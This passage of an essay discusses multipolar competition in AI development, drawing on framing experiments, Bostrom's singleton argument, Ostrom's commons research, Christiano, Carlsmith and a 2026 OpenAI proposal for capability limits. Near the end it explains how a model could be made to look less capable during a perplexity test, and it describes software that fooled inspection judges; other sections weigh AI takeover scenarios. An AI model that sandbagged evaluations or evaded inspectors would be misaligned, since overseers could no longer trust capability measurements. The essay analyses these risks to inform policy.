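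Psychologists have tested a small part of the idea. Varda Liberman, Steven Samuels and Lee Ross (2004), in *The Name of the Game*, had Stanford students play seven rounds of a prisoner's dilemma for money. They told half the players that it was the Wall Street Game and the other half that it was the Community Game, but the rules and payments were identical. About a third of the players cooperated in the Wall Street Game, and about two thirds in the Community Game. If players pair up at random, both cooperate in about 11% of pairs in the Wall Street Game and 44% in the Community Game.

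The students' characters made much less difference than people expected. Hall advisers had nominated some students as especially likely to cooperate and others as especially likely to betray their partners, but the two groups cooperated about equally often. Liberman and colleagues found much the same with trainee pilots in Israel, who were nominated by their flight instructors. Each experiment had only a few dozen players, so the exact cooperation rates are uncertain.

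Later work supports the effect but narrows it. In *Social Framing Effects*, Tore Ellingsen, Magnus Johannesson and colleagues (2012) found that people cooperated more in a game called the Community Game than in an identical one called the Stock Market Game. The difference vanished when only one of the two players could choose what to do, and also when one player moved first and the other could see the move. So the name apparently changes what people expect from the other player rather than making them kinder, and those who would cooperate with a cooperator act on that expectation. Consistent with this, Anna Dreber and colleagues (2013) found that such labels had no significant effect when one player divided money and the other had no say.

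What companies hear about their rivals can matter only if their best choice depends on what those rivals do. In the payoff table for two AI developers at the start, rushing gains a developer one point whatever the other does, so the best choice is always to rush. Suppose instead that two careful developers get 5 each, perhaps because customers trust the whole industry more, and the other payoffs stay the same. The last two columns show the average result of each choice.

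| Payoff when both are careful | Chance that the rival is careful | Being careful brings | Rushing brings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, as before | one third | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 3, as before | two thirds | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| 5 | one third | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| 5 | two thirds | 3.3 | 3.0 |

With the original payoffs, a selfish developer should rush whether it expects Wall Street or a community, so changing the story would not help. With the new payoffs, it should rush if it expects Wall Street and be careful if it expects a community. Nobody knows which set of payoffs is closer to the AI industry's. If it is the new set, an influential essay or speech calling the race inevitable could lead developers to rush.

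The experiment shouldn't be applied directly to companies, because the players were strangers with a few dollars at stake, while executives have billions at stake, know their rivals personally and take advice from lawyers. But executives also have to guess their payoffs, which the students could read on a sheet of paper, so a story could influence executives more. Shared expectations of restraint between competitors can also hurt customers, as when the AI sellers kept prices high.

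Research on economics students comes closer to testing whether a theory of selfish competition makes its readers selfish. Robert Frank, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan (1993), in *Does Studying Economics Inhibit Cooperation?*, found that about 60% of economics students betrayed their partner in a prisoner's dilemma, compared with about 39% of other students. The economics students may have learned this in class, or selfish people may be more likely to choose economics. Daniele Girardi and colleagues (2021), in *Does Studying Economics Make You Selfish?*, compared changes in students who took one of four economics courses with changes in students who didn't, and found no discernible effect on how selfish the students were or how selfish they thought other people were.

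That is some reassurance about Alexander's blog post, because a term of lectures on self-interest should influence people more than one long post. It does not excuse a company that tells regulators its rivals will never stop, because that claim can affect what governments and other companies do even if it changes nobody's character.

### Where the charge fits

The criticism that these arguments mistake human institutions for natural law applies well to universal claims, only sometimes to claims about the present, and hardly at all to conditional claims. Several texts contain more than one kind of claim.

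| | Strength of claim | Does the charge fit? |
|---|---|---|
| Alexander on the lake | Conditional | No, since a fine or a contract changes the result |
| Alexander on business practices that "Moloch" sets | Universal | Yes |
| The 2023 pause letter | About the present | No, since it asks people to stop |
| Anthropic's reasons for dropping its promise | About the present | Only partly |
| Dafoe on military and economic competition | Conditional | Mostly not |
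| Hendrycks's 2023 paper | Mostly conditional | Partly, where it predicts selfishness |
| Hendrycks's slides | Universal | Yes |
| Waite on who wrote the rules for AI companies | Universal | Yes |
| Mechanize on full automation | Universal | Yes |

Anthropic is a hard case because it both forecasts the competition and takes part in it. Its warning that careless developers would set the pace of AI development could be true under present rules, and the company recommends changing those rules. But it is also one of the few organisations whose conduct determines whether the prediction comes true.

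Hendrycks calls for coordination, as critics of naturalisation do. But his prediction that AI systems will be selfish is open to Boudry and Friederich's objection that it overlooks the role of humans, who select AI systems much as breeders select animals.

Some of the critics also mistake human institutions for natural law. Butterick approves of Winner's attack on talk of inevitability, yet he opens his essay with the Colorado River carving the Grand Canyon and uses it as his model for effects that nobody intends. Schneier and Sanders spend most of their essay arguing that market incentives are a choice, but then write that China's success with open models illustrates the futility "of any pledge to scale back deployment". That success shows only that a pledge might achieve little if China doesn't sign it.

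## Can rules that limit competition survive competition?

Proponents can answer the charge of naturalisation by pointing out that institutions compete too. A town can keep Alexander's lake clean by paying an inspector, but neighbouring towns with more ruthless rules may then outgrow it. The same could happen to a country that chooses rules to restrain competition.

Bostrom (2004) gives the best-known version of this regress in *The Future of Human Evolution*. He imagines "uploads", emulated human minds that can copy themselves almost instantly. Some uploads keep their friendships, games and art, while others give up everything that doesn't raise their output. A government could protect the uploads that keep these things with taxes and subsidies, but Bostrom argues that selection "would simply reemerge at a higher level", between governments.

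Suppose the hard-working uploads in one country would grow their wealth by 4% a year and the leisured ones by 2%. The two groups start out equally rich, and the government taxes the hard-working group to subsidise the leisured one so that both grow by 3%. Neither group then displaces the other within the country. But a neighbouring country that has only hard-working uploads grows by 4%, and if the two countries start out equally rich, the neighbour is twice as rich after about 72 years. Bostrom thinks uploads could double their numbers within days, so this might happen far sooner. A government that foresaw this might drop its policy before falling behind, much as Anthropic dropped its unconditional promise.

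The regress doesn't threaten rules that make a group more productive, an important exception that Bostrom mentions in passing. The farms on a clean lake together earn $700,000 a month, while those on a fully polluted one earn nothing, so competition between lakes favours one with an inspector who keeps it clean. But if a rule protects a rare bird at the farmers' expense, a rival lake without the rule can sell cheaper fish.

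AI safety rules could be of either kind. A rule might cost a country $20 billion a year and prevent an average of $100 billion a year in damage worldwide. If the country adopts the rule alone, it gains only if it would have suffered more than 20% of that damage. Otherwise, it gains only if other countries adopt the rule too.

Bostrom considers whether people could instead stop ruthless uploads from arising. Error-correcting codes could prevent accidental changes during copying, but minds also change by learning, and some people alive today would willingly give up leisure to make more copies of themselves. He concludes that if competition leads to disaster by default, only a singleton could prevent it. A singleton is a single authority strong enough to solve the world's major coordination problems and prevent rivals from arising. Because it has no outside competitors, it can limit competition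 internally without losing out to them. It could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, a stable alliance, or even a moral code that everyone enforces.

Bostrom says that nobody knows whether the disaster is the default outcome, and that he aims to undermine confidence that evolution will turn out well.

### Three ways out

In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Guive Assadi accepts that there is more than one way to avoid an "evolutionary" future, meaning one in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. The main historical example is the rise of farming. Early farmers were sicker and worse fed than hunter-gatherers, but they could feed more people from the same area, so they tended to win fights over land.

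A world government, strong coordination between independent states, or a lasting advantage for defence over attack could prevent such a future. Defence helps because a society that nobody can conquer can survive even if it is inefficient. The sea once protected Tokugawa Japan and the hunter-gatherers of the Andaman Islands in this way.

Assadi turns this into a lower limit on the probability of an evolutionary future, leaving aside the chance of extinction:

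P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defence, given neither of these)

Someone who puts these probabilities at 70%, 60% and 50% should think an evolutionary future at least 21% likely. If the three were equal, each would have to be about 22% to bring that minimum down to 1%. The person would then have to be about 78% confident that each way out would work, even if the others had failed. Assadi concludes that few people have good grounds for so much confidence.

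The formula assumes that an evolutionary future is certain if all three ways out fail. Someone who thought it only 50% likely in that case would halve the limit to 10.5%. Assadi also argues that such a future may not come soon, because technology now changes too quickly for any way of running a society to stay the best long enough to displace the others. This applies Winter's requirement about time to countries, and the protection would end if technology stagnated.

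### Pastures and fisheries

In *The Tragedy of the Commons*, the biologist Garrett Hardin (1968) treated ruin as what normally happens to a shared resource. In his example, herdsmen keep adding cows to an open pasture until it fails, for the same reason that Alexander's fish farmers switch off their filters. He proposed private property or "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon" as the remedy.

Hardin also argued that appeals to conscience are self-defeating because of selection. If a government asks people to have fewer children, those who comply leave fewer descendants than those who don't. If children inherit or learn the tendency to comply from their parents, it becomes rarer. This argument has the same weakness as the Quiverfull movement, since children often don't keep their parents' attitudes.

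*Governing the Commons*, by the political scientist Elinor Ostrom (1990), describes people who avoided Hardin's tragedy of the commons. In the Swiss mountain village of Törbel, residents formed an association in 1483 to manage their shared pastures and forests. A rule from 1517 forbids anyone to send more cows to the mountain pasture in summer than they can feed through the winter. A farmer with enough hay for five cows therefore can't buy ten more in spring and fatten them on the shared grass. Neighbours can check this because they can see both the cows and the hay. An official fines anyone who breaks the rule and keeps half the money, which gives the official a reason to look for violations.

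Assadi cites another of Ostrom's cases, the fishers of Alanya in Turkey. In the 1970s they divided their waters into numbered spots, drew lots for starting places, and moved along one spot each day. Everyone got a turn at the best spots, and whoever was due at one had good reason to chase off an intruder. Ostrom still rated the arrangement fragile.

By comparing cases like these with failures, Ostrom identified eight features that lasting arrangements tended to share:

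1. Everyone knows who may use the resource and where it ends.
2. The rules suit local conditions, and people's benefits roughly match what they put in.
3. Most people affected by the rules can take part in changing them.
4. The monitors are users themselves or answer to the users.
5. Penalties start small and grow with the seriousness of the offence.
6. People can settle disputes quickly and cheaply.
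7. Outside governments let the users make their own rules.
8. Larger systems organise these tasks in several layers.

In 2010 Michael Cox and colleagues reviewed 91 studies of such communities and found good support for these principles. Hardin admitted in 1998 that he should have written about an "unmanaged" commons.

This is strong evidence against the view that shared resources always end in ruin, but weaker evidence against Bostrom's argument. A village that overgrazed its own pasture gained no power over Törbel, so Törbel didn't have to compete with more ruthless villages to survive. Törbel also had courts and governments above it. Where governments are unhelpful, local rules can fail. In Mawelle, a Sri Lankan fishing village, people took turns fairly, but politicians kept officials from enforcing a limit on the number of nets, and people added nets until the profits were gone.

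Ostrom and four colleagues listed further obstacles to scaling up in a 1999 article in *Science*. Global agreements involve more people with less in common, and countries can refuse to join. Change is also faster, and people have only one planet to experiment on. The Alanya fishers spent about a decade on trial and error, and if they had failed, others could have learned from it.

Still, states have reached at least one strong global agreement without a singleton. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited CFCs, chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Its members agreed to stop trading in CFCs with countries that hadn't joined, so a country that stayed out lost customers and suppliers. This gave countries an incentive to join, and eventually all of them did. The agreement also succeeded partly because companies could develop substitutes for CFCs at a bearable cost. That might not be possible for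 the most capable AI.

### Can careful actors copy the winners?

Another reply to Bostrom doesn't require anyone to restrain competition. Paul Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), whose name comes from game theory, considers the possibility that for any strategy an AI with bad goals could use to gain influence, a group of people with similar resources could use an equivalent one. A company run by an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips might be very good at investing, inventing and bargaining. People with equally good AI systems could do the same things and spend the proceeds on something better. If they began with 90% of the world's resources, they would expect to keep about 90%.

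Christiano treats this as an assumption to examine and lists many ways it could fail. The most basic is that people might not manage to build AI that is both capable and on their side. Humans are also physically fragile, so an AI could threaten them in ways they can't threaten it. In the comments, Christiano adds that people might hand their resources to a badly designed AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time.

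Wei Dai, who often writes about AI safety, objects that an AI which defers to its users will also go along with their mistakes, and so may lose to one that doesn't defer. Users may also not understand a clever strategy well enough to approve copying it.

How much the handicap of being careful matters depends on whether it recurs. Suppose careful actors start with 90% of all resources. If they lose a tenth of what they own once, they still have 89% of what remains. If instead careless actors grow 1% faster every year, they will have half of all resources after about 221 years.

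In the 2025 talk "Can goodness compete?", the philosopher Joe Carlsmith uses this idea to separate two problems that he thinks "Meditations on Moloch" conflates. In the first, such as an arms race, everybody would prefer a different outcome, so coordination can solve the problem, at least in principle. The second, harder problem arises when one side's values themselves give it a competitive advantage.

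Carlsmith's extreme example is a "locust", an agent that wants only to grow and use up resources as fast as possible. Two ordinary rivals racing across space could agree not to burn whole galaxies for a little extra speed, since both have other uses for the galaxies. A locust would burn one galaxy to reach the next one 1% sooner, and it has no reason to accept a deal because it wants to burn things. More ordinary handicaps in competition include refusing to lie and stopping to think about whether a plan is right.

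Whether locusts would win depends on facts that nobody knows. One commenter on the talk gives an 80% chance that defence beats attack in space, in which case careful societies could hold what they have. The same commenter estimates that ignoring locusts would reduce the future's value by about 20%. Carlsmith is surprised at how confident people are about space warfare. He also points out that competitiveness needn't form a single ranking, since a shark beats a gorilla in water and loses to it on land. A world of locusts might also keep intelligence, and perhaps consciousness, because building spaceships requires intelligence and may require consciousness.

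Carlsmith still concludes that the best futures probably require people to prevent some kinds of competitor from arising or growing. That supports much of Bostrom's case for central control, but to restrain competitors with particular values, not to limit competition in general.

### Institutions that no longer need people

Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a nearer danger in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they need people to run them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. These people can strike, leave or refuse to fire on a crowd. If AI does all their work more cheaply, competition pushes each institution to use it, and people lose their bargaining power even if no AI rebels.

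The losses could also reinforce each other. Companies that earn their money from AI can lobby for laws that suit them, and a government that gets its taxes from those companies has less reason to listen to voters. In rich countries, income taxes and social insurance contributions supply about half of government revenue, so the change could be large. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to states that depend on oil revenue, whose rulers often neglect their citizens.

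The main criticism, which readers raised when the paper appeared on the forum LessWrong, is that people with trustworthy AI systems would foresee this. Their AIs could warn them, represent them and manage their property. Carlsmith illustrates the difference between doing work and directing it with a security guard who protects someone's children according to the parents' values. In the same way, people could be useless as workers and still decide what the AI economy is for. He adds that human labour will not stay competitive in the long run.

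Kulveit and colleagues can reply that foresight alone doesn't get anyone out of a multipolar trap. A voter whose AI explains the problem still has only one vote, and a company whose AI recommends restraint still has rivals. The criticism is strongest for people who own a lot of property and have courts that protect it. Everyone else may be in more danger from AI's owners taking power than from AI taking it.

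Another objection is that institutions also serve people they don't need. Democracies pay pensions to people who will never work again, although pensioners vote and workers expect to become pensioners. Norway is a better counterexample, because it has a great deal of oil money and still treats its citizens well. But it was a firmly established democracy before it found the oil, which suggests that people should secure their rights before they lose their bargaining power.

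### The cost of a singleton

An authority that nobody can replace may turn out to be bad. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* traces the fear of global tyranny to Immanuel Kant and describes a related worry that a single government would erase distinct cultures. Assadi quotes the economist Bryan Caplan's argument that a totalitarian world state could stagnate without being overtaken, since it would have no rivals. Its subjects would have no freer country to compare it with or escape to. Hanson has a milder fear, that a world government would rot.

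Even a small risk becomes serious over time if the result is permanent. If a world government had a 1% chance per century of becoming a permanent tyranny, the chance of this happening within 10,000 years would be about 63%. Competition erodes good institutions, but it also removes some terrible ones. The same risk in a single country would be less alarming, because its neighbours might outperform it, shelter its refugees or overthrow its rulers.

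Bostrom accepts that a singleton might increase the risk of permanent oppression, and leaves open whether anyone should work towards one now. He also says that a singleton could be minimal and hardly disturb people's lives. Keeping it minimal would be difficult, because an authority able to stop every dangerous AI project must be able to find them all, and that much surveillance would also help a government find its critics.

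This is a reason to prefer the narrowest rule that works. An agency that inspected only the largest AI training runs would be much less dangerous than a world government, and several governments could share control of it. But it would not stop the kind of competitor Carlsmith worries about if that competitor could grow without large computers. Assadi, too, suggests in a footnote that promoting coordination between states may be more promising than promoting world government.

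### A proposal to limit superintelligence

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed an agreement of this narrower kind in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026. They want AI developers to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and to show that their safeguards are good enough before passing each threshold. The limits could rise as safety methods and people's own abilities improve.

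Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, reports that OpenAI wants these limits because even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. OpenAI also says it would rather never build superintelligence than give up that control.

The same day, Amodei called for a "speed limit" on AI development. According to *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026), Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve later ones. The two rivals publicly asked for restraint within hours of each other, as one would expect if they were in a multipolar trap and wanted to get out, though asking for restraint is also good publicity.

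Their agreement would need a way to measure models. A week earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested perplexity (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). Perplexity describes how well a model predicts text. If a model gives each correct next word a probability of one in four, its perplexity is 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely words. Better models have lower scores, so a limit would forbid models that score below some number.

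But perplexity leaves out much of what makes models capable. A limit on it could lead developers to use more reinforcement learning, which can make a model much better at tasks without making it better at predicting text.

Perplexity is also easy to game. During the test, a developer could mix its model's predictions equally with random guesses, which would halve the probability given to nearly every correct word and so roughly double the perplexity. The developer could then remove the guesses after the test. The test would therefore have to detect models that have been made to look less capable than they are. Perplexity also doesn't offer a simple comparison between AI and people, since even small, old language models predict the next word better than humans.

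Even with a better measure, inspectors would need to see the model itself, and each developer would have to trust the inspectors' tools. Assadi describes a 2015 programming contest that tested how hard it is to trust such tools. Contestants wrote software that looked harmless to expert judges but cheated in an imaginary nuclear inspection. The winning program could accept an object with very little nuclear material as a real warhead, so a country could get credit for dismantling weapons it had kept.

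Members would also have to expect to lose more than they gained by breaking the agreement. Assadi discusses a proposal by Jon Hovi and colleagues that countries joining a climate treaty should pay a large deposit in advance and lose it if they cheat. Suppose an AI developer could gain $10 billion from secretly passing the limit, and inspectors would catch it half the time. The deposit would have to be more than $20 billion to deter it. No deposit would deter a developer that expected passing the limit to give it permanent control of the industry, so inspectors would have to catch a breach early enough to stop it.

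If six developers each had a 95% chance of complying with the agreement in any year, all six would comply for five years only about 21% of the time. At 99% each, they would do so about 74% of the time. An agreement that collapsed after one breach would therefore be fragile. Ostrom's graduated penalties would work better, at least for breaches that inspectors caught before serious harm occurred.

The regress then returns, because if only American companies joined, developers elsewhere could overtake them, and if only some governments enforced the limit, companies could move to other countries. One possible answer, based on the Montreal Protocol, is for members to refuse outsiders something they need, which for AI would probably be advanced chips and access to customers. This could work while a few countries control the supply of chips, but it would become harder as others learned to make them.

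OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, from September, calls for matching national and international standards, common measurements and shared reports of incidents. These would help developers and governments notice when someone breaks the rules, but wouldn't necessarily enable them to stop it.

Somebody must also decide when to raise the limit. If the developers decide, they can agree to raise it whenever it starts to constrain them, and they could use the same meetings to keep new competitors out. OpenAI has itself written that no company or oligopoly should control the economy. If governments decide, they gain power over a technology that their armed forces want. In *People must remain in control of the future*, a short commentary on the proposal, the education writer and researcher Stephen Downes (2026) calls its "evolving limits" a fancy way of saying that there are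 no limits. His criticism is about right if the companies approve their own increases, but too harsh if independent inspectors have to approve each one.
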